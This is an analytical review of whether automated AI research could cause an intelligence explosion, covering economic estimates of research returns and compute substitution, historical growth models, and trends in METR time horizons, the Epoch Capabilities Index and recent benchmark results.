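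In the standard constant-elasticity formula, σ measures how easily researchers and compute can substitute for each other. If the two have equal weight and the number of researchers grows a millionfold while compute stays the same, research output only doubles when σ is 0.5. When σ is 0.8, output rises about fourteenfold, and no number of researchers could raise it more than sixteenfold. When σ is 1, it rises a thousandfold and has no upper limit. So if σ is below 1 and the number of experiments can't grow, the loop eventually slows down, whatever the value of r. Published estimates of σ range from no substitution at all to easy substitution.

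The number of experiments could grow, though. Eth and Davidson point out that better software also reduces the compute that each experiment needs. If researchers could train a system like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Suppose the compute needed for a useful experiment falls as fast as the compute needed to run an AI researcher. Then both inputs double whenever S doubles, so research output doubles too, and the growth equation still applies even if σ is zero. Researchers can also learn about large systems from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems it had trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

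The main question is therefore whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments that use little compute. If they have to test each idea in the largest model their chips can train, reducing the compute needed for small experiments won't help much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. It also describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, AI would stop improving on a fixed stock of chips, however good the algorithms became.

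But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected more chips every year. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The leading companies haven't worked for long with a fixed stock of chips, so the history of AI doesn't show how well this would work. Eth and Davidson lowered their best guess for r from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2 to account for the problem, and the new range is consistent with either an explosion or a fizzle.

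The number and quality of chips won't stay fixed either. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, separate the software feedback loop from two others, one through better chip technology and one through producing more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add a financial loop, in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable again. In principle, this loop could sustain an acceleration even if the software loop were too weak to do so alone. They expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

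### Limits to software

Even if r is above 1 when AI takes over research, it can't stay there forever. For any fixed stock of chips there is presumably some best possible software, and once it is reached r is zero, because further research can't improve it. Eth and Davidson, like Chalmers, see no good reason to think this limit is only slightly above the human level. They expect developers to train the first AI systems that can take over research with orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses before adulthood, which suggests plenty of room for more efficient learning.

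The distance to the limit is one of the main inputs in Davidson and Houlden's later model, which also includes the initial speed-up when AI takes over and the diminishing returns to researchers working in parallel. The limit affects how large an explosion can be, while r affects how soon the gains arrive. If software could improve only a thousandfold and the limit were abrupt, researchers in the worked cases above would reach it in under five years with β at 0.3 and in about thirty years with β at 0.9. If ideas became much harder to find near the limit, the last part would take longer in both cases.

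In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) treats improvements as if they reproduced. The reproduction number compares how much a gain in AI's research ability helps the next round of research with how much harder that research has become. This number is r in the basic growth equation. It can stay above 1 for a while and then fall below 1 as researchers use up the ideas within one approach to AI, so an explosion can start and then end. A major scientific advance might start another.

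Burtsev also shows why rapid progress isn't proof of an explosion. If a company doubles its research budget, AI may improve faster even though each improvement still contributes too little to the next one to sustain an explosion. The reproduction number can also be above 1 for an industry when it is below 1 for every company. Suppose there are two companies, and each improvement leads to 0.7 further improvements at the company that made it and 0.5 at its rival, which copies the idea or buys the tool. Neither company's loop would grow on its own, but each improvement leads to 1.2 more across the two companies.

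### How long each cycle takes

If β is 0.3, the twentieth doubling in the worked case takes about a week and the fortieth less than three hours. Eth and Davidson note, however, that training a leading model can occupy large data centres for months. They argue that companies can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could make a run three times shorter and leave a tenfold gain for making the system larger. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

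The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the length of the feedback cycle matters much more than this. He calls it the generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI system to the better system it helps to build. The growth equation has no generation time because it models improvement as continuous, so every gain immediately helps to produce the next.

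Ord first shows that the equation's form leaves out a third possibility, in which growth is faster than exponential but capability stays finite at every date. When the growth rate rises as a fixed power of S, faster-than-exponential growth always reaches infinity at a definite date (a vertical asymptote on a graph). But if a system with capability A gains capability at a rate of A × log A, its percentage growth rate keeps rising, so it overtakes every exponential without ever reaching infinity. Only a narrow range of formulas behaves like this in continuous models, but it is the normal result when improvements come in separate steps.

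For example, suppose a new generation of AI arrives every six months, and its capability equals the previous generation's capability plus the square of that capability. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in two and a half years, far faster than exponential growth. But capability never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. In the continuous version of the same rule, capability becomes infinite after six months.

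A model in which AI improves in separate generations has a vertical asymptote only if infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, which Ord calls the Zeno condition. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, satisfy it because they add up to two years. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but they fail the condition because their sum grows without limit. If the condition holds, each generation can add the same amount as the last, or even less, and still produce an asymptote, provided that the total of the additions has no upper bound. If it fails, there is no asymptote, however much each generation adds.

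In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a feedback loop in which AI researchers speed up the computers they run on. If each doubling of computing speed made the researchers twice as fast, the first doubling might take two years, the next one year and the next six months. Because each doubling would take half as long as the one before, computers in this model would become infinitely fast after four years.

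Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that software accounts for a small part of what makes AI better, and the gains would probably run out if the model itself stayed the same. Designing better pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes months. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. AI could shorten many of these generation times substantially, but each could still have a minimum.

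He thinks AI could plausibly improve in several phases. At first it improves exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, generation times fall, so progress becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times stop falling, progress is exponential again, at a much higher steady rate, and eventually levels off. Burtsev's equations contain a similar speed limit. If each gain leads to one twice as large in the next six-month development cycle, the extra gains can't double more than once every six months, however much a company spends on research.

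This counts against a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, but much less against an intelligence explosion. Ord says even a constant tenfold speed-up of AI research would bring many of the same dangers.

Ord's result also limits what anyone can infer from recent trends. A measure of AI capability could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the next and so on, and still be finite at every date. A few years of accelerating returns are therefore evidence for a singularity but can't confirm one, because whether it happens depends on the whole future relationship between capability and progress. Close to the threshold, small measurement errors can also reverse the prediction.

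A measure can go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. If AI stopped making mistakes on a set of tasks, its average time between failures would be infinite, and its success rate would be 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks METR tests, but it might still learn less efficiently than a person.

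### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, ask about the present. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI alone could keep AI progress speeding up without any growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. To find out whether that is happening, they multiply three numbers:

- how strongly algorithmic efficiency responds to research effort, which is r again;
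- how strongly research effort responds to AI capability;
- how strongly AI capability responds to algorithmic efficiency.

Each number is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If their product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. In the basic model, software that is twice as efficient provides twice as many researchers, so the last two numbers cancel out and the outcome depends only on r.

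Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple every year. They measure the effect of algorithms on capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Across past models, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 goes with a gain of about 6.5 ECI points. They assume that better algorithms help as much as extra compute does.

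They had almost no evidence on how much a more capable model adds to research effort, so they calculated how much it would need to add to pass the threshold, which was about 15% more research productivity for each ECI point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

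Cunningham and colleagues then compare the threshold with a rough estimate of the actual effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that using Claude made them four times as productive. That averages about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold, so the loop was not yet self-sustaining. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become about ten times as productive.

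The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and the staff reported it in Anthropic's documentation for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. It also describes only human work, which is one part of research. But the percentage may have risen recently, because the latest models probably help researchers more per point than earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

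The threshold is just as uncertain. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when every stage of development is counted. With that figure and no other changes, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so the loop would already sustain itself at 9%. But research inputs may also be growing faster than the threefold a year they assume, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

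Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be temporary. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. If AI made the first half free, training would become only twice as efficient, and progress would then stall until AI could improve the other half too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might rapidly get better at optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, without getting much better at most paid work. An explosion in AI research could then happen without the economy taking off.

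AI companies could make these calculations much more precise. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much the companies spend on running AI for research. They would like the companies to run randomised experiments in which some teams get extra staff or extra compute. As a cheaper substitute, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and with both.

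## What past research and economic growth show about diminishing returns

Whether automated research would speed up or slow down depends mainly on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Economists have to estimate r from data, using fields where they can compare research effort with results.

### Ideas are getting harder to find

The best-known data come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). Their paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, and tracks both across a range of industries, products and firms. Their clearest case is Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years. Maintaining that pace takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity in the chip industry fell by about 6.8% a year,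 according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). Bloom and colleagues found research productivity falling everywhere they looked, and the blog Nintil cites a later study that found the same decline outside the United States.

These results rule out the most optimistic model of research, in which growth is proportional to the number of researchers. *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* (Ritter, 2026) describes this model, for which Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize. It sets β to zero in the growth equation, so ideas never get harder to find. Postwar American data contradict it, because productivity grows more slowly now than in the 1950s and 1960s even though research has expanded. The share of inventors in the American workforce, for example, more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, according to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*.

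Sceptics such as Thorstad doubt an explosion, citing the difficulty of finding new ideas. But an automated loop slows down only if ideas get harder to find fast enough to outweigh the extra researchers, which didn't happen in the chip industry. If research productivity falls by 6.8% a year while chips improve at a steady rate, research effort must be growing by about 7% a year, doubling roughly every ten years. Chip density doubles five times in that period, so r for chips is about 5, far above the threshold of 1.

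A note from the think tank Equitable Growth, *Must-Read*, objects to the way Bloom and colleagues measure difficulty. Chips became about 32 million times as dense over 25 doublings, and the next doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones together, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more people than the first did. That's a reasonable objection to the word "harder", but it doesn't change r. The loop depends on the percentage gain, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers, however efficient it was before.

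Bloom and colleagues' figures for overall productivity in the American economy imply an r of only about a third, far lower than in the chip industry. So r can be well above or well below 1 depending on the field, and neither of these estimates is for AI software.

### Estimates for software

In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho looked at software directly. They estimated r at roughly 0.8 for Stockfish, a free chess program, and at roughly 1.4 (with a wide margin of error) for computer vision. Whitfill and Wu reviewed this work in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and concluded that r may be above 1, but that the evidence is imperfect and differs between contexts. Eth and Davidson's range of about 0.5 to 2 also includes 1.

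The estimates fall on both sides of 1 partly because nobody knows the rate of software progress precisely. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. If research inputs triple every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, they double every 7.6 months, and r is about 1.5 at the fast end of that range and 0.5 at the slow end. The data are therefore consistent with both an explosion (r above 1) and a fizzle (r below 1).

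The choice of input matters even more. Suppose a company's software becomes three times as efficient each year, while its research staff grows by 50% and its research compute quadruples. Then r is 2.7 measured against staff but 0.8 measured against compute. Both figures are valid, but they measure returns to different inputs, and an automated loop would multiply the researchers without necessarily multiplying the chips. The figure for the chip industry has the same ambiguity. Bloom and colleagues count researchers by dividing research spending by wages, so their count includes laboratories and equipment, and their data reflect what happened when people and equipment grew together.

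### Can more researchers make up for scarce compute?

Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to try to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily researchers can replace compute. If σ is above 1, a loop with a fixed stock of chips can explode, provided r is also above 1. If σ is below 1, it can explode only if ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible because a fixed team of human researchers could then cause an explosion.

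They infer σ from how the companies' mix of compute and staff changed as prices changed. In their baseline model, σ is 2.58, which means that companies can easily substitute between compute and staff. If wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies would use about six times as much compute per employee.

Their second model counts experiments rather than raw compute. It assumes that researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the largest current models, so experiments grow as those models do. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments grows too.

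The same history supports opposite answers depending on whether one measures the price of computation or the price of a near-frontier experiment. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their costs, which looks like companies replacing people with something cheaper. But the largest models grew faster than the price of computation fell, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

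Neither estimate is solid. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on most companies' research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and the second estimate depends on how headcount changed. They acknowledge that it could be badly wrong. If the baseline were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the answer, but doing so reverses it.

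The practical difference is large. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), expects each automated researcher to do about fifty times as much work a week as a human one. The table applies a fiftyfold increase in research labour to four of Whitfill and Wu's estimates. It holds compute (or the number of experiments) fixed and assumes, for illustration, that the two inputs have equal weight.

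| Version of the estimate | σ | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute, baseline | 2.58 | 19 times |
| Raw compute, data from 2020 onwards | 1.49 | 13 times |
| Raw compute, with compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | 6 times |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10, treated as 0 | None |

Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1 and 2.58 is above it. By their condition, a loop with a value of 0.89 would eventually stall, though possibly after large gains. With equal weights, research could become about 325 times as productive before the shortage of compute stopped further gains, although getting close to that limit would take an enormous number of researchers. For people living through the process, the difference between 0.89 and 0 would probably matter more than the difference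 between 0.89 and 1.

Whitfill and Wu's second model also assumes that people and AI are equally good at extrapolating from small experiments. If AI were better at this than people, the bottleneck would be less severe.

### The cost of recent AI progress

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas revisited the question in November 2026, in *Are We Approaching an Intelligence Explosion?* By Smith's account, they find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

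The rising cost of AI research is evidence of diminishing returns in AI itself. But Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in chips, where r was about 5, so rising costs alone don't mean that progress will fizzle out. Part of any increase may also reflect higher prices, as companies bid against each other for the same engineers and chips, rather than harder problems.

In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano said AI was probably as big a revolution as the Industrial Revolution. But he expects bottlenecks to keep growth from speeding up as much as Silicon Valley predicts. For example, any cancer drugs AI invented would still have to go through years of clinical trials.

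Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, partly because each gain in AI capability should speed up research less than the last. Cunningham and colleagues' main estimate implies that less than a doubling in its strength would be enough, and one of their alternative assumptions implies that the loop already sustains itself. Both analyses appeared in September 2026. Naam says that better data are needed and that he could be wrong, as forecasters who underestimated AI have been before. His caution seems right, given how far apart the estimates are.

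### Economic growth over thousands of years

Some forecasters look at a much longer record. For most of history, a larger population produced more ideas, which increased the food supply and let the population grow further. The economist Michael Kremer showed in 1993 that this loop could explain why the world's population grew faster as it got larger. Research kept getting harder as people used up the easy ideas, but growth still sped up because each improvement supported more potential inventors.

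David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted an equation to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. The equation lets the growth rate depend on the size of the economy and adds random shocks. It allows for steady exponential growth, but the best fit was faster, and in the median projection world output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite. He thinks the result shows that the world economy may be less stable than standard models imply, and that it could collapse as well as take off. Growth can also be faster than exponential and still remain finite at every date, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* showed for AI.

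In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson divides the same history into hunting, farming and industrial eras, each with its own roughly steady growth rate. Pueyo, in *The Dawn of Magic*, gives rounded doubling times of 250,000 years for the number of hunters, 1,000 years for the number of farmers and 20 years for the industrial economy. By these figures, the move to farming made growth 250 times faster, and the move to industry made it another 50 times faster. If a third transition were about as large, the economy would double every one to five months.

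That forecast rests on two transitions, and Hanson himself said the pattern only weakly suggested a new era within a century. Popular versions extend the series to make it look stronger. Pueyo puts the length of DNA, the size of brains, the number of people, the output of the economy, the density of chips and the cost of AI tasks into one sequence, but these are different quantities, and there is no reason their doubling times should form a single curve. Hanson is also sceptical that today's AI is the start of the next era. He argues in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that even large and accelerating gains in mathematics and coding needn't have huge effects on society soon, because AI has made little progress in most other jobs.

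It is hard to tell whether Roodman's curve or Hanson's steps fit the record better, because for most of the past twelve thousand years, "world output" is an estimate of population multiplied by a guess about income. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early data are too unreliable to show a smooth acceleration, and that the Industrial Revolution may have been a one-off change.

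The recent data are much better, and they don't fit an approaching singularity. World population growth peaked in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half. Economic growth has slowed too, though it should be rising steeply by now if Roodman's equation is right that it reaches infinity in 2047. Roodman noted that growth in recent decades had been lower than the equation implied.

A good explanation for the slowdown is that people began to have fewer children once they became rich enough, so extra output stopped producing extra inventors. Someone who expects explosive growth can accept this and argue that AI would restore the feedback loop, since a company can spend revenue on more AIs that do research without waiting for the population to grow. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* describes two ways automating research could offset diminishing returns. Research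 in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. The second is similar to the loop that Kremer described. If both operate, growth could become explosive even if the returns in each field were too low to sustain it alone. So the slowdown is strong evidence against the idea that growth accelerates automatically, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if machines did the research.

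William Nordhaus, another Nobel-winning economist, looked for early signs that machines were restoring the loop. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he argued that computing can cause runaway growth only if it can easily replace other inputs, such as labour. If this were happening, productivity growth should be speeding up, and a growing share of income should be going to the owners of capital, especially computers and software. He found that income was shifting towards capital, and that computers and software made up a growing share of that capital. But productivity growth wasn't speeding up, and most of his tests came out negative, so he concluded that a singularity was not near.

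Nordhaus's data end before the current AI boom, so his result doesn't rule out a change since then. His tests also measure the whole economy, where an intelligence explosion inside a few companies might not show up until late. They remain useful because anyone can repeat them with new data.

### From human researchers to automated ones

Nearly all of this evidence describes research by people, whose numbers grew slowly. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed nothing to research at the four companies before 2025, though they consider 2024 borderline. No dataset covers a period in which AI did all the research, so every estimate of r for an automated loop is an extrapolation. There are reasons to think these estimates could be too high and reasons to think they could be too low.

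It could be too high because research effort in the past grew gradually. The eighteenfold increase in chip researchers took about four decades, which gave newer researchers time to learn from earlier ones. If a company increased its research labour eighteenfold in a few months, many of the new AI researchers might duplicate each other's work or wait for the same experiments to finish. As copies of a few models, they might also get stuck on the same problems for the same reasons.

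It could be too low because some of the past decline may be due to human limits that AI doesn't share. Scientists have to learn more than their predecessors did to reach the frontier, which leaves them fewer working years to advance it. An AI company has to train a model only once to get any number of experienced researchers. Ritter also reports that the White House's science office seems to blame the slowdown on problems at funding agencies and universities, whereas many economists think discoveries have become harder to make. If the White House is even partly right, the historical data overstate how quickly ideas run out, and an AI laboratory wouldn't face all the causes of the slowdown.

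More historical data of the same kind won't show which of these errors is larger, because companies have nearly always added people and compute together. To find out, researchers would have to change the two separately. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues for experiments that do this, and Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ.

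## Trends in AI capability and in the resources behind it

Until someone runs those experiments, most forecasters plot how AI has improved in recent years and extend the line. They don't have to estimate r or σ, because the line already reflects whatever has driven progress so far. But they still have to choose what to measure and which years to include, and assume that the causes of past progress will last.

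### METR's time horizon

The best-known curve shows METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because ordinary test scores are hard to interpret. A model that goes from 40% to 60% on a set of programming puzzles has improved, but the score doesn't show how much of a programmer's job it could do.

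They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones, which takes about eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For the rest, its researchers estimated the time. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to each agent's results:

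chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%.

For example, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Its 50% horizon is about 12 hours, and its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. Those figures imply a b of about 0.6. On that curve, the model's chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at 12 hours. It has a 66% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour one.

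A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, not to how long the AI works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every 12-hour task. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

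The table uses the estimates that METR (2026) published in January, after enlarging its task set to 228 tasks, except for the last two models, whose values are later. In March, METR corrected an error that had inflated some recent values by up to a fifth. The correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.5 from 5.3 hours to about 4.9.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
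|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | too uncertain to state |

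Horizons therefore grew more than 270-fold in about three years.

### How the start date changes the forecast

The doubling time depends heavily on which models a forecaster includes. METR's January estimates imply that the horizon doubled every 196 days if the trend starts in 2019, every 131 days if it starts in 2023, and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. Over a year, the slowest rate multiplies the horizon by 3.6 and the fastest by 17.

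Kwa and colleagues count a working month as 167 hours. That is about 31 times Opus 4.5's January figure of 320 minutes, or just under five doublings. Starting from that model's release in late November 2025, a forecaster would get these dates for an AI that completes one-month tasks half the time:

| Trend starts in | Doubling time | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
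| 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

The first and last dates come from the same measurements but are almost a year and a half apart. Starting from Opus 4.6 at 12 hours instead gives February 2028 on the slow trend and January 2027 on the fast one.

There are good arguments for using either trend. The longer one rests on more history, so forecasters who use it are less likely to mistake a brief spurt for a lasting change. But if the underlying process changed in 2024, data from earlier years no longer describe it. Forecasters who relied on the longer trend have recently been too cautious. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, already higher than the "somewhat less than 20 hours" that the older trend implied. Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated Opus 4.6's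 horizon at 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative.

The shorter trend depends on fewer models and on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with METR's original tasks and 89 with the enlarged set. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, had estimated it at about 135 days for that year so far, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer run. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress had become somewhat faster, but not much.

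Part of the acceleration may also come from how METR measures difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks hardly became more difficult for AI as human time rose from 2 to 30 minutes, so extending a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models made that easier gain between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would exaggerate their progress during 2024.

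That can't be the whole explanation, because the horizon also grew quickly beyond the easy stretch. It rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every 113 days. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months, or roughly 128 days. A recent doubling time of three to four and a half months therefore seems better supported than either end of METR's range.

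### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A forecaster who doubts METR's tasks can instead look at Epoch AI's index, the ECI. It combines many tests because each one is useful only for the short time between models scoring near zero and models scoring near 100%. Epoch estimates the difficulty of each test and the capability of each model together, using scores from models that have taken overlapping sets of tests, so two models can be compared even if they have never taken the same test. The zero point and the size of a point are arbitrary, and Epoch set them by assigning a score of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

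The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score grew by about 8 points a year until around April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards.

It has grown at roughly that rate ever since. An Epoch estimate from September 2026 gives 14 points a year since late 2024, and the rise from GPT-5 to Astra works out to about 16 a year. OpenAI's version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The higher figure could reflect a slight acceleration, but a two-point difference between two versions of an index is weak evidence.

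Anthropic's internal version shows a clear acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate relies partly on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by the old pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

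A single jump could have ordinary causes. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, weighed several of them soon after Mythos Preview appeared. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times as large and that Anthropic had brought forward a large increase in training compute. Anthropic had also been behind on Epoch's index, so it may have been catching up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered a fluke or an unusually large training run more likely than AI speeding up its own development. He proposed watching whether the model's 80% horizon reached six hours. On METR's chart it was about four hours, more than three times the figure for Opus 4.6 but less than he had expected.

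The two public measures agree fairly well. Among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five ECI points has accompanied each doubling of the 80% horizon, so a gain of 14 or 15 points a year implies a doubling about every four months. The measures aren't fully independent, because both lean towards mathematics, coding and other tasks whose answers a computer can check.

### Two hard tests that fell quickly

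FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch commissioned from specialists. When Epoch launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which is 42 out of 43, and then solved the last problem that no AI had managed. Epoch declared the test saturated, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

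The number of problems fell from 50 to 43 because Epoch replaced the set with a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). This followed a review that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including those in the easier tiers. Some of the early failures may have been due to wrong answers in the test's key. The 5% and the 97.6% are therefore not strictly comparable, but no plausible correction would account for most of the difference.

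ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar, game-like environment by trying things. People can solve all the environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best leading model scored 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra had two different scores from the same day in September, 63% and 99.9%.

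The scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives 62.7% for its standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. The 99.9% comes from a second harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model. The higher figure is the better measure of what the best available system can do, but the lower one is better for tracking progress since March because the earlier scores came without those features.

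Scores can rise this quickly even if AI is improving at a constant rate. On a hard test, they would stay near zero for years, rise sharply once AI's ability matched the difficulty of most of the problems, and then level off. If the problems are similar in difficulty, the rise takes very little time. Companies also work to raise scores on the tests that attract attention. These results are better evidence against predictions that such problems would remain unsolved for a decade than for faster progress in AI.

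### What the measurements miss

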